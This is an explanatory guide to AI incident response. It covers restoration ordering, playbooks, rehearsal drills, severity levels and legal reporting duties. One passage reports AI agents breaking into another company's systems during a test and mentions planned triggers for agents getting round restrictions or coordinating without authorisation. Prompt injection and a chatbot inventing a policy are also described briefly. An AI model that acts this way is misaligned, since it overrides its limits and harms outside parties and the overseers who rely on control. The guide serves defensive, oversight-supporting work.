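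*A Review on Response Strategies in Infrastructure Network Restoration* (2024) traces research on scheduling a single power repair crew back to 1999. A 2012 paper was the first to schedule several crews across linked power and gas networks, and a 2013 paper covered power and communications. According to the review, some methods for power networks leave out factors such as travel time between repairs, links to other networks, and budgets.

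Software dependencies behave much like the power lines that Tan and colleagues describe. Crews can repair a line at the far end of a branch before one near the source, but nobody at the far end gets power until both work. Likewise, an engineer can fix the dispatch software while login is down, but dispatchers can't use it until login is restored.

### The ratio rule

With these estimates in hand, an operator with one repair team can calculate the best order. Number the jobs in the order the team does them. If job *j* has harm rate *h*ⱼ and the team finishes it at time *C*ⱼ, then

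total harm = *h*₁*C*₁ + *h*₂*C*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*C*ₙ.

Total harm is smallest when the team does the repairs in order of harm rate divided by repair time, highest first. W. E. Smith published this rule in 1956, and *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) includes a short proof.

The proof works by swapping two neighbouring jobs, A and then B. Job A now finishes later by B's repair time, which adds *h*_A × *p*_B of harm, where *p* is repair time. Job B finishes earlier by A's repair time, which saves *h*_B × *p*_A. No other job's finish time changes. The swap reduces total harm exactly when *h*_B/*p*_B is greater than *h*_A/*p*_A, so any order that isn't sorted by this ratio from highest to lowest can be improved by swapping two neighbours.

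Sorting jobs by their ratio of harm rate to repair time can schedule a prerequisite too late, because repairing it may prevent no harm directly. A login service that nobody uses for its own sake, for example, has a ratio of zero and would be repaired last. In the method Lenstra and Shmoys describe, when a prerequisite has a lower ratio than the job it unlocks, the planner combines the two into a single job, adding their harm rates and repair times. If the prerequisite unlocks several jobs, Tan and colleagues look for the combination with the highest ratio.

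Utilities already use something close to this rule. Tan and colleagues point out that the Edison Electric Institute's advice to restore the most customers in the least time amounts to ranking repairs by customers restored per unit of repair time, with customers in place of harm. The power company FirstEnergy instead sends crews to the largest outages first, which ignores how long each repair takes. In simulations, Tan and colleagues' method did better than these practices. But they assigned the importance of each location at random, so the simulations test the sequencing, not whether utilities can judge importance well.

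### Six services and one repair team

Suppose a contractor runs five services on one AI model for public and private customers. The model fails, and a separate login service goes down too. One team has to move the services to a substitute model and repair the login, which the ambulance dispatchers need in order to work. The harm rates are in arbitrary points, and all the numbers are invented.

| Service | Harm per hour | Repair hours | Finished at hour, ratio order | Harm, ratio order | Finished at hour, strict ranking | Harm, strict ranking |
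|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid forecasting | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Hospital alerts | 6 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 12 |
| Fraud screening | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 27 |
| Login | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ambulance dispatch | 10 | 4 | 9 | 90 | 7 | 70 |
| Customer chat | 1 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| **Total** | | | | **135** | | **152** |

Grid forecasting has the highest ratio of harm rate to restoration hours, at 4, so it goes first. Hospital alerts and fraud screening tie at 3, so either can go next. Login and dispatch together have a harm rate of 10 and take five hours to restore, which gives a ratio of 2. Chat comes last at 0.5. A strict ranking that restores everything that protects life first, then utilities, then commerce, produces 17 more points of harm than the ratio order.

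Ignoring the dependency would be slightly worse than either. If the team sorted the jobs by their individual ratios, it would repair dispatch by hour eight but repair login last, so dispatchers would wait until hour eleven. The total would be 154.

A manual fallback makes more difference than any sensible reordering. Suppose dispatchers can assign ambulances by phone and paper map, which cuts the harm rate from 10 to 2. The total for the ratio order then falls by 72 points, from 135 to 63. Switching from the worst order to the best saves only 66 points, from 201 to 135, as long as the team repairs login before dispatch.

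This assumes that the fallback is ready immediately. If the team has to spend the first hour setting it up, every repair is delayed by an hour and the total rises to about 87, still far below 135. The ratio rule would also put this setup first, because it removes 8 points an hour for one hour's work, a better ratio than any repair on the list.

A second team would also help, but it makes the best order much harder to find. Tan and colleagues show that the problem with several teams is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They suggest working out the order for one team, then giving the next job on that list to whichever team is free. They prove that with *m* teams this produces at most 2 − 1/*m* times the least possible harm, or 1.5 times with two teams. In the example, two teams using the list would produce 87 points of harm, while the best plan, which starts on dispatch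 earlier, would produce 81.

The estimates will be wrong. Ayalon and Cohen (2026) show in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* that if each job may take up to α times its estimate, the ratio order for one team produces at most √α times the harm of a perfect plan based on the true times, and no other fixed rule can guarantee better. So if repairs can take four times as long as expected, the harm is at most double that of the perfect plan.

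The proof assumes the harm rates are known. The same limit holds when only the harm rates are uncertain, because swapping each job's harm rate with its repair time and reversing the order leaves the total unchanged. But harm rates are usually much harder to estimate than repair times. If they could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, α would be 100, and the ratio order could cause ten times as much harm as the best order. Most errors would do less harm than this worst case, but the possibility is a good reason not to take small differences between ratios seriously.

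### Whether fraud screening should come before ambulances

The ratio order restores fraud screening at hour four and ambulance dispatch at hour nine, which many people would find appalling. Moving login and dispatch ahead of fraud screening would restore dispatch one hour sooner, saving 10 points, but it would also leave fraud unscreened for five more hours, adding 15.

People who want to weigh all harms on one scale can argue that every restoration order trades one harm against another, even if nobody writes down the numbers. If life has absolute priority, preventing fraud can never justify delaying dispatch by a minute, however large the losses. Ambulance services don't follow this rule, since they have budgets and don't station a crew on every street. Financial harm can also become physical harm, as when a pensioner whose account has been emptied may go without heating. The strict order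 also ranks grid forecasting below hospital alerts, even though blackouts kill people.

However, deaths are irreversible, whereas a bank can refund stolen money. Restoring fraud screening first spares many account holders a modest loss, but a patient who waits too long for an ambulance may die. The estimates are also likely to be biased. Fraud losses appear in a ledger, while deaths caused by slower ambulances are hard to identify among people who were already very ill, so a planner who counts only what is easy to measure will tend to favour the bank. Tan and colleagues don't resolve this, because they let the utilities decide how much each location matters.

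In this example, the two sides differ less than they seem to. If the harm rate for ambulance dispatch were 16 instead of 10, the ratio rule would put it ahead of fraud screening, and nobody can estimate harm rates accurately enough to tell 10 from 16. If the planner more than doubled the harm rates of both life-safety services, the ratio rule would give exactly the strict ranking. So a supporter of the common scale who thinks these rates undervalue life can raise them without making life infinitely important.

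A recovery time objective is another way to protect ambulance dispatch. If dispatch must be back within eight hours, the best order is grid forecasting, hospital alerts, login, dispatch, fraud screening and chat, with a total of 140. That's only 5 points above the minimum, a difference well within the error of the estimates. No order could meet a four-hour objective, because login and dispatch take five hours even if the team starts with them, so meeting it would require a fallback.

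The most sensible policy is probably to give life absolute priority when setting up fallbacks and to use the ratio rule for most of what follows. This is close to FEMA's practice of stabilising a service first and repairing it later. Once dispatchers are working by phone, the strict ranking produces 96 points of harm, against 63 for the ratio order. The policy still needs some judgement. With the fallback running, dispatch and login have a ratio of 0.4, so the rule would now repair customer chat before ambulance dispatch. No manager should accept that order, since it only reduces total harm from 63 points to 62.

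### What AI developers publish

An operator's restoration order is less useful if its AI developer restores customers in a different order. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for ChatGPT users* (2026), a notice about an hour-long disruption in January, says that a customer's availability "may vary depending on their subscription tier" and on the model and features in use. This caveat explains the company's availability figures and doesn't promise to restore anybody first. Tiers also depend on what customers have bought, so a hospital may have the same tier as an advertising agency. No AI developer appears to publish a restoration order based on what customers use its models for, although some may have private agreements.

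Telephone companies have a restoration order through the US priority programme for telecommunications lines. According to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, applicants outside the federal government need a federal agency to sponsor them. The sponsorship requirement makes it harder for a business to call itself critical, and a scheme for services that depend on AI would need a similar check.

A restoration order would help with only some failures. If a model gives wrong answers because of a fault in its weights, the developer can send a corrected version to everyone at once. Priority matters more when capacity is short, for example when servers come back gradually after an outage and can handle only a fifth of the usual requests. The developer could then serve emergency dispatchers before customer chat, provided it already knew which requests came from dispatchers.

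Until a public scheme exists, operators can try to get priority through their contracts. NIST similarly recommends that agreements with hardware suppliers specify who gets priority for replacements if a disaster affects many customers, and notes that organisations whose processes affect health and safety often come first. An AI developer might not reconnect an ambulance service before a shopping chatbot if the ambulance service's contract lacks such a clause.

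## Writing and rehearsing a response playbook

A playbook is a written procedure for one kind of incident, with triggers, steps, roles and conditions for ending the response. A hospital can rank its AI functions well and still respond slowly if the nurse who notices a wrong dose at night doesn't know whom to call. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the NIST guidance that several AI frameworks build on, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) concede that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation. They suggest covering the most common incidents, plus any procedure that staff may need in a hurry, such as redeploying the login system.

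### The parts of a playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a playbook with six parts: the type of incident, how to detect it, how to judge its severity, containment steps, recovery steps and a communication plan. It doesn't list a condition for closing the incident. Nelson and colleagues want organisations to use criteria to declare the end of recovery, and an operator should add these criteria as a seventh part.

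OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), which a panel of experts wrote for security teams, describes two kinds of alarm for detecting incidents. One goes off when a single measure crosses a threshold, such as more than 1% of outputs containing profanity. The other goes off when certain signals occur together, such as a 20% fall in the model's confidence and three times as many unfamiliar inputs. OWASP recommends linking each alarm to instructions that name the person on call and list the checks for the first hour.

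Neither kind would necessarily detect a wrong drug dose in a polite, confident answer. A hospital could test for such errors directly. Suppose that every hour it gives its assistant 50 old prescriptions, drawn at random from a large bank with known correct doses. The assistant normally gets 1% of them wrong, and the hospital wants to know quickly if the error rate rises to 10%. If errors are independent, the possible alert thresholds compare as follows.

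| Wrong answers needed for an alarm | False alarms while the assistant is normal | Chance of catching a 10% error rate in one test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | About two a day | 97% |
| 3 or more | One every three days | 89% |
| 4 or more | One every 26 days | 75% |

If an alarm only prompts a pharmacist to check the assistant, three is a sensible threshold. If it switches the assistant off, four is probably better, because a threshold of three would shut it off every three days for no reason, and staff would soon find a way to disable the test. None of these thresholds catches small faults well. An assistant whose error rate had doubled to 2% would take more than two days, on average, to get four wrong in one test. The hospital therefore also needs a trigger based on what its pharmacists see.

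OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 in each of five areas and takes the highest score as the overall severity, which prevents several minor effects from hiding a disastrous one. If an AI system's function is only mildly impaired (2) but it has leaked highly sensitive data (4), the incident is critical, whereas an average would put it at about 2. Staff still need estimates of harm per hour to choose between two incidents that both score 4, such as a data leak and a failure of ambulance dispatch.

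The score then sets time limits. In OWASP's example of a critical incident, staff start containment within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and have the AI service running within eight. The four-hour limit looks unrealistic for many AI failures, given that Anthropic's engineers needed over a week to find one of their bugs. An operator can still meet an eight-hour limit if the limit is for restoring the function the model performed, not the model itself.

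The right containment steps depend on how the system is built. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests quarantining the document source for a model that retrieves documents, resetting the memory for one that remembers earlier conversations, and disabling the tools for an agent. It also wants responders to make forensic copies before they contain anything. That makes sense before resetting a memory, because the reset destroys evidence. But if a hospital system is suggesting wrong doses, nurses would go on reading them while an engineer copied files. Hiding the suggestions from nurses destroys no evidence, so a playbook should put that first, copying second and resetting the memory last.

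The copies have to include the model's answers, because running the same prompts again may not reproduce them. Investigators also need the model's version, its settings, the documents it retrieved and any tools it used.

The recovery part of the playbook should have separate steps for restoring the function and for reconnecting the model. Nelson and colleagues suggest sorting containment measures by how long they may last, such as an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one with a two-week limit, and a permanent solution. The same idea works for fallbacks. Two pharmacists working overtime are an emergency workaround, and if the playbook sets an expiry date for it, a manager has to find more staff before the pharmacists are exhausted.

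The communication section of the playbook consists mostly of messages that lawyers have already approved, along with names and phone numbers. OWASP recommends a second communication channel outside the organisation's own systems. Operators should also check whether their chat or email software depends on the supplier whose model has failed.

In an incident with an AI model, the emergency can end once the fallback is stable and staff have checked everyone who may have come to harm. The investigation may continue for months after that, with the model switched off throughout. If the playbook doesn't separate these two endings, managers may feel pressure to reconnect the model just to close the incident.

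### Who may switch the model off and on

The Coalition for Secure AI gives a sample table of responsibilities. When a team takes a model offline, the incident commander, who leads the response, is accountable for the decision. An AI engineer carries it out, the legal team advises, and the communications team is informed. The table also covers declaring an incident, investigating it, speaking to outsiders and writing the final report, but it has no row for putting the model back online.

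OWASP gives the decision on a rollback or shutdown to someone else, a "model governance lead" who also checks documentation and compliance. An operator that copied from both guides could have two people who each expect the other to decide. The operator should choose one, name a deputy for every shift, and say whether the engineer has to wait for the lawyers. If the system is giving wrong medical advice, the engineer can act first and tell the lawyers afterwards.

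There is a good case for letting more people switch a model off than on. If a hospital pharmacist switches off a working model when a fallback is ready, the hospital loses some staff time, but switching on a faulty one may give patients wrong doses until somebody notices. The case is weaker where there is no fallback, because switching off is then dangerous too. A dispatch centre that can't assign ambulances without its model shouldn't let a single operator turn it off after one odd answer. It could let operators require a human check of each suggestion and leave shutdown to the shift supervisor.

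In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI's on-call staff had traced an alert to the same kind of test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. In its August report on the incident, OpenAI said it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI safety incident plan.

The protocol is to have severity-based triggers that require staff to escalate certain behaviours, such as attempts to get round restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. Written triggers help because they leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call. OpenAI also said it would specify which teams must take part and who can make important decisions, including pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying those affected and approving restoration.

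Including restoration fills the gap in the Coalition's table in principle, but the report describes work in progress. OpenAI didn't name the teams or say who could approve restoration. The triggers also concern signs of misalignment, so a routing bug that sent hospitals wrong doses might not set off any of them. Before signing a contract, an operator could reasonably ask its developer who can approve returning a model to service after an ordinary fault.

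### A playbook for a dosing assistant

The hospital in this example has an AI assistant that suggests drug doses to doctors and nurses. Pharmacists can do the same work, but more slowly. The details are invented, and a real hospital would set its own numbers.

| Part | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Incident | The assistant suggests wrong doses. Staff use this playbook whether or not anyone knows why. |
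| Start when | A wrong suggestion reaches a patient, pharmacists reject two dangerous suggestions in one shift, or the assistant gets four answers wrong in an hourly test. |
| Severity | Critical. The incident commander may lower it once the assistant is off and pharmacists have found no patient with a wrong dose. |
| First 15 minutes | The duty pharmacist turns off the suggestions without waiting for approval and phones every ward. Staff use printed dose tables, and a pharmacist checks each new high-risk prescription before anyone gives the drug. |
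| First hour | IT staff save the prompts, answers, model version and retrieved documents. Pharmacists list the patients whose doses came from the assistant since the fourth-last clean test, then check those on insulin, opioids and blood thinners first. |
| Restoration | The function counts as restored when pharmacists are checking all new doses and the rota covers the next three days. The commander reviews the rota daily. |
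| Communication | The commander calls the developer's emergency contact and the manager on call, who deals with regulators and families. Wards get a prepared message after the phone call. |
| Reconnection | The chief pharmacist and the medical director must both approve, using a separate checklist. |
| Closing | Pharmacists have checked every patient on the list, each harmed patient has a named doctor, and the fallback has run for three days without a serious error. The assistant may still be off. |

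The pharmacists go back four tests because a faulty assistant can pass a single test by chance. An assistant with a 10% error rate passes an hourly test about 25% of the time, so it would pass four in a row about 0.4% of the time. If the error rate turns out to be lower than 10%, they have to go back further. A longer list delays the check on each patient, so they start with the drugs most likely to kill someone.

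The printed tables can also be wrong. If a hospital last printed them two years ago, switching to them may replace one source of bad doses with another, so someone has to be responsible for updating them.

### Playbooks that software can run

Some of these steps are too urgent, or too easy to forget, to leave entirely to people. CACAO, short for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations, is a standard format for playbooks that software can read. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a version 2.0 playbook as a set of linked steps. An action step contains a command for a computer or an instruction for a person. Other steps run several actions in parallel, branch on a condition, repeat an action while a condition holds or start another playbook.

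The hospital's response in the first 15 minutes would be easy to write as playbook steps. One step would turn off the suggestions, while parallel steps saved the logs and paged the duty pharmacist. A manual step would have the pharmacist phone the wards. A repeating step could remind the commander to review the rota each day until the assistant was back in service.

A shared format also lets organisations exchange playbooks. Each playbook can carry a digital signature so the recipient can check that nobody has altered it, and only its original creator can update or revoke it. These safeguards matter because a playbook can be used to switch off a hospital's software.

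The Coalition's first sample playbook checks training data for signs of tampering. A program scores the data for anomalies, then a person reviews the scores and confirms whether tampering is likely. This division makes sense because the program is faster and the person can recognise a harmless oddity. The playbook has a priority of 2, a severity of 75 and an impact of 60. Such ratings can help software sort playbooks, but they are assigned to the playbook, not to the services people depend on.

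Even the Coalition's own samples don't use the format consistently. The sample for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, uses a step type called "decision", which the same document doesn't list among CACAO's step types. Strict software might reject the file, so an operator should at least load its playbooks into the software it plans to use before relying on them.

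### What the frameworks leave to the operator

The main frameworks help with different parts of a playbook, and the operator has to supply most of the restoration order itself.

| Framework | Most useful for | Treatment of restoration order |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Policies, authority, and criteria for starting and ending recovery from any cyber incident | Organisations should check that essential services return "in the appropriate order", which is left unspecified |
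| Coalition for Secure AI | The structure of a playbook, roles and sample workflows | "Restoration prioritization" is on a list of recovery tasks, without a method |
| OWASP | Severity scores, time limits and team structures | Incidents are ranked by severity, and critical AI systems get tighter time limits |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Designing systems so that staff can see a fault and isolate it | The aim is to keep unaffected parts running, so that less needs restoring |

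Nelson and colleagues reasonably leave out the order in which to restore services, since they can't know whether a reader runs a hospital or a bookshop. They also tell organisations to start their continuity and disaster recovery plans when necessary, and those plans would normally include a ranking of services. But if the security team has the playbook and the continuity team has the ranking, responders may never look at the ranking. A hospital can avoid this by copying its restoration order into every playbook, which takes a page.

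For the response itself, Nelson and colleagues' rule is that a team with limited resources should prioritize incidents by factors such as how critical the affected system is, how badly its function has suffered and how recoverable it is, rather than handle them first come, first served. The last two factors resemble harm rate and repair time, though the rule doesn't combine them into a formula.

Japan's AI Safety Institute starts from the design of the AI system. It asks how far staff can follow what the system is doing as it runs (observability) and how far they can limit its effects (controllability). Ideally, they can do both. Staff who have only observability can watch a failure but can't intervene, while those who have only controllability tend to shut down too much. If staff have neither, nobody is really managing the system.

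Suppose the dosing assistant retrieves its advice from 40 documents, and one contains an outdated dosing table for children. If the logs show which document each answer came from and staff can block documents individually, they can block that one and keep the rest of the service running. Otherwise, they have to shut down the whole assistant. Adults would lose the service unnecessarily, but a shutdown is still safer until someone has good evidence that the fault is confined to one document.

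The Institute also recommends a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working when the AI system malfunctions. A simple way for a hospital to apply this is to make sure its off switch doesn't depend on the assistant or its login. A more ambitious proposal is to have another AI system diagnose an incident and contain it automatically. This could be much faster than relying on a human team. But if the second system used the same model or supplier as the first, both might fail together, so the pharmacist would still need her own off switch. The Institute presents all this as a concept and leaves detailed procedures to later guides.

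### Rehearsing the playbook

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident while a facilitator adds developments. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding one every quarter, with people from several departments and a different type of scenario each time. OWASP suggests including ethical dilemmas and legal reporting, with advisers present.

A good scenario for the hospital would withhold the cause. The facilitator might begin with one wrong dose of insulin, then announce that the developer's status page shows no problem, the latest hourly test was clean, and the medical director isn't answering her phone. The group has to decide whether to switch the assistant off anyway. The hospital's playbook states that they should if the dose reached a patient. If many participants disagree, it is better to find out during the exercise than during a real incident.

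Talking through a plan doesn't show how long each step takes. To measure response times, the Coalition recommends technical drills, in which teams test their containment and recovery steps. In a hypothetical drill, a pharmacist takes four minutes to confirm a wrong dose, then 16 to find a manager who can authorise a shutdown. Turning off the suggestions takes one minute, and the last ward confirms that they are off nine minutes later. Containment starts after 21 minutes, which misses OWASP's 15-minute limit. Letting the pharmacist act alone would cut that to five minutes, whereas faster software would save at most one minute.

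A rollback drill measures how long it takes to return to an earlier version of the model, prompt or configuration. It can also show that the earlier version no longer works, for example because the developer has retired the old model or the hospital has since rewritten its prompts for the new one. This drill is safest on a copy of the system, using old prescriptions.

The most realistic rehearsal is to switch the model off on purpose while people are using it. A hospital could start by turning off its AI assistant in one ward for one hour on a quiet weekday, with an extra pharmacist on duty and a rule for turning it back on if staff fall behind on checks. Staff might discover that another program had been using the assistant's output and that nobody had recorded the dependency.

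A live drill puts real patients at some risk, and doctors may object to it, so the hospital should begin with simulations. But the assistant will fail some day when no extra pharmacist is standing by. If managers think a planned hour without it would be too dangerous, the fallback isn't ready.

It is hard to show how much rehearsals improve real responses. The Coalition and OWASP recommend exercises without giving results from teams that have tried them. Serious failures are rare, so a study would need many organisations or many years. Organisations that rehearse frequently are probably better run in other ways too, so simply comparing them with those that don't would be misleading. Asking people after an exercise whether they feel better prepared mostly measures their confidence, which could rise even if the plan is bad.

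A hospital's own record of successful drills is also weak evidence. If every drill has the same chance of failing, four successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. Twelve successes lower that limit only to 22%. These limits apply to real incidents only if drills are just as difficult, and they may not be, because staff often know that a drill is coming.

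Drills are worth running because they find specific faults, even if nobody can measure their overall effect. One failed drill is enough to show that a phone number is wrong or that nobody on the night shift can turn off the assistant. After each drill, the hospital should correct the playbook and repeat the step that failed.

### The trouble with sorting playbooks by cause

Many sample playbooks assume that responders know, or can soon find out, what caused the incident. The Coalition for Secure AI offers six playbooks, all for attacks, including tampering with training data, prompt injection and the theft of cloud credentials. OWASP opens its guide with several incidents, including one in which an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy with no attacker involved. But its guidance for particular events comes under three headings: attacks on AI systems, on supply chains and on outside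 model providers.

If the hospital used the Coalition's prompt injection playbook when its assistant started suggesting wrong doses, it would first scan users' inputs, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns. The workflow ends if the scan finds nothing. The scan would not detect a bug in the developer's servers, so in that case the playbook would finish after two steps with the assistant still running.

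The workflow is also incomplete when there is an attack. If the scan finds malicious instructions in the agent's configuration, the workflow takes the agent offline, alerts the security team and records the incident, but has no step for replacing the work the agent was doing.

The sample is for security teams looking for one kind of attack. They need that kind of detail once they know the cause, because removing a poisoned document takes different steps from correcting a bad server setting. A playbook sorted by cause is therefore useful later in the response, after a procedure based on the symptoms staff can see. The hospital's staff can start the symptom-based procedure as soon as a pharmacist spots a dangerous dose, and open the prompt injection playbook if investigators find an injection.

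## Declaring an incident and notifying authorities and those affected

A playbook takes effect only when somebody declares an incident. Until then, a pharmacist who notices a wrong dose is dealing with it alone, and nobody has called in extra staff or phoned the developer. Legal deadlines for reporting usually run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so delaying the declaration doesn't extend them.

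### Severity levels

Staff use an incident's severity level to decide whom to alert and how quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests considering how bad the incident is, how far it has spread, what regulators will want to know and how it affects patients or customers. It gives no numerical thresholds, so each operator has to set its own. The hospital with the dosing assistant might use the thresholds below, which are invented and use the same 1-to-4 scale as OWASP's.

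| Level | Example thresholds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Staff notice odd answers, none of them dangerous | The system's owner looks into it the next working day |
| 2, moderate | Pharmacists reject one dangerous suggestion, or the assistant is down and the fallback is working | The duty manager checks within four hours |
| 3, serious | Dose checks have been missing for 15 minutes with no fallback, or someone or something has entered a hospital system without permission | A commander takes charge within 30 minutes |
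| 4, critical | One of the playbook's triggers occurs, such as a wrong suggestion reaching a patient, or dose checks have been missing for an hour | A commander takes charge at once, and containment starts within 15 minutes |

A failure at level 3 or 4 triggers a formal incident. Under the time limits, a loss of dose checks moves from level 3 to level 4 after an hour without anyone having to argue for it.

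Staff should choose the incident's severity level by the worst outcome they can't yet rule out, because "no evidence of harm" may mean only that nobody has checked the patients.

### Who declares and who takes command

In the Coalition's sample table, an AI engineer declares the incident and the incident commander is accountable for the decision. Lawyers and the communications team are only informed, so neither can delay it. But the person who spots a wrong dose is usually a nurse or a pharmacist, and there may be no commander until someone declares an incident. The hospital can solve both problems by letting any clinician declare an incident and keeping a commander on call.

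The role of commander comes from the incident command system, which Californian fire agencies developed in the 1970s after crews from different agencies struggled to work together on large wildfires. One commander sets the aims and is responsible for the whole response. Everyone else has one supervisor, and each supervisor directs roughly three to seven people. As an incident grows, the commander delegates parts of the job, for example to a liaison officer who deals with outside organisations.

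With one commander, responders spend much less time keeping each other informed. If ten responders all update each other, there are 45 pairs of people who have to stay in touch, but if one of them is the commander and the rest update only that person, there are nine. Having one commander also prevents contradictory orders, such as one manager telling an engineer to roll back the model while another tells her to leave it unchanged for the investigators. The commander doesn't have to understand the model better than the engineers do, and probably shouldn't be the person debugging it.

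### False alarms and late declarations

Declaring too early wastes staff time, and declaring too late lets the harm continue. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *L* the extra harm from waiting if the failure is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. Declaring now is better when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *L*).

Suppose a pharmacist on the night shift suspects that the dosing assistant is faulty but could leave the matter to the day team, who arrive in eight hours. If it is faulty, 0.3 wrong doses an hour will reach patients, or 2.4 by morning. The hospital would spend 120 staff hours to prevent one wrong dose, so the loss from waiting (*L*) is equivalent to 288 staff hours. A false alarm would take 12 hours of overtime (*F*). She should therefore declare an incident if she thinks there's more than a 4% chance that the fault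 is real.

This also helps with the hourly test. An alarm set at four wrong answers goes off falsely about 14 times a year. If the assistant develops a real fault about once a year, roughly 7% of alarms are real, which is enough to justify declaring an incident. With the threshold at three, fewer than 1% would be real, which is too few.

But 14 out of 15 declarations would still be false, and staff who have sat through ten may be slow to respond to the next. The formula omits this effect unless the hospital adds it to *F*. It would be better to make false alarms short. The pharmacist could hide the assistant's suggestions and run 200 old prescriptions through it. A normal assistant would get about two wrong and a badly faulty one about 20, so she could often send everyone home within the hour.

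Where there is no fallback, as in the ambulance dispatch centre, declaring an incident shouldn't automatically switch the model off, because a false alarm could then kill people too.

### What the law requires

Four legal duties apply most directly to AI failures, and two of them are in the EU's AI Act. The Act calls the operator a "deployer" and whoever puts a system on the market under their own name a "provider". The provider may be the developer or a firm that built a product on the developer's model.

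| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who reports to whom | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | Provider to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | In effect, no. It starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
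| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning one of the most capable | "Without undue delay" | The model's provider to the EU's AI Office | Yes, since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services; the 24-hour notice goes to a suitable authority, such as the police | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
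| New York, RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No. It starts on 1 January 2027 |

It is unclear when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of the rules on high-risk AI because the technical standards were late. It didn't postpone Article 73 by name, and the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026 in the amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central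 bank, concludes in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the reporting duty starts on the postponed dates. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and the later date applies to AI in regulated products.

Even then, many incidents will fall outside Article 73. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A fatal dose from the hospital's assistant might also fall outside it. If the assistant is legally a medical device, the current text in the European Commission's *Article 73* limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries are then reported under the older rules for medical devices.

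Article 55 already applies, but it sets no deadline in days. It is also unclear whether it covers damage done by a developer's unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins once a model is on the market, but the model mainly responsible for that breach was internal. California seems to have anticipated this. According to CounselStack's copy of SB 53, the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model.

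The two American laws differ most in when the reporting period begins. A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, and could argue that discovery requires confirming the facts. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the 72 hours begin as soon as the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes that New York's law, unlike California's, covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

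Both laws target disasters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists triggers that include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that injures someone. A server bug that made a model give wrong doses probably wouldn't qualify, no matter how many patients it hurt.

Neither American law requires the operator to report. In the EU, an operator will have to tell the provider about a serious incident immediately. The law firm Freshfields says that under the Commission's draft guidance, the provider's duties pass to the operator if it can't reach the provider, for example because the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours. A hospital that leaves a message on Friday evening and gets no reply may therefore become responsible for the report on Saturday. Other laws may also apply, including data protection law and the EU's rules for banks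 and critical infrastructure, and the Coalition advises asking a lawyer which ones do. It's best to do that before an incident and put the deadlines in the playbook.

None of the four duties requires a developer to tell the people or organisations it has harmed. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so a victim can't use that law to obtain one. Personal-data laws often require notice to individuals, but they don't help a company whose server an AI agent has entered without touching personal data. Operators can ask for prompt notice in their contracts with the developer, but outsiders have no such contract.

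A useful notice to an affected organisation gives the times of the incident, the systems involved, how the AI got in or what it got wrong, and what the recipient should do. It should separate confirmed facts from suspicions. Patients need simpler information, such as which drug to stop taking and whom to call.

### Saving evidence before a rollback

A rollback may stop the harm but also remove the evidence of what caused it. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect later study of the causes. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the draft guidance the same way.

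The restriction applies only to investigations, and it requires the provider to inform the authorities, not to wait for their permission. The same paragraph requires a risk assessment and corrective action without delay. An engineer who stops the system from showing wrong doses to nurses isn't investigating, and she changes nothing inside the model. Before trying different prompts on the live system to find the fault, she should make a copy of it and have someone notify the authority. The provider may send an incomplete report at this stage and complete it later.

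Before the rollback itself, responders should save the following.

| What to save | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and, if possible, weights | Whether an update caused the failure | Developer |
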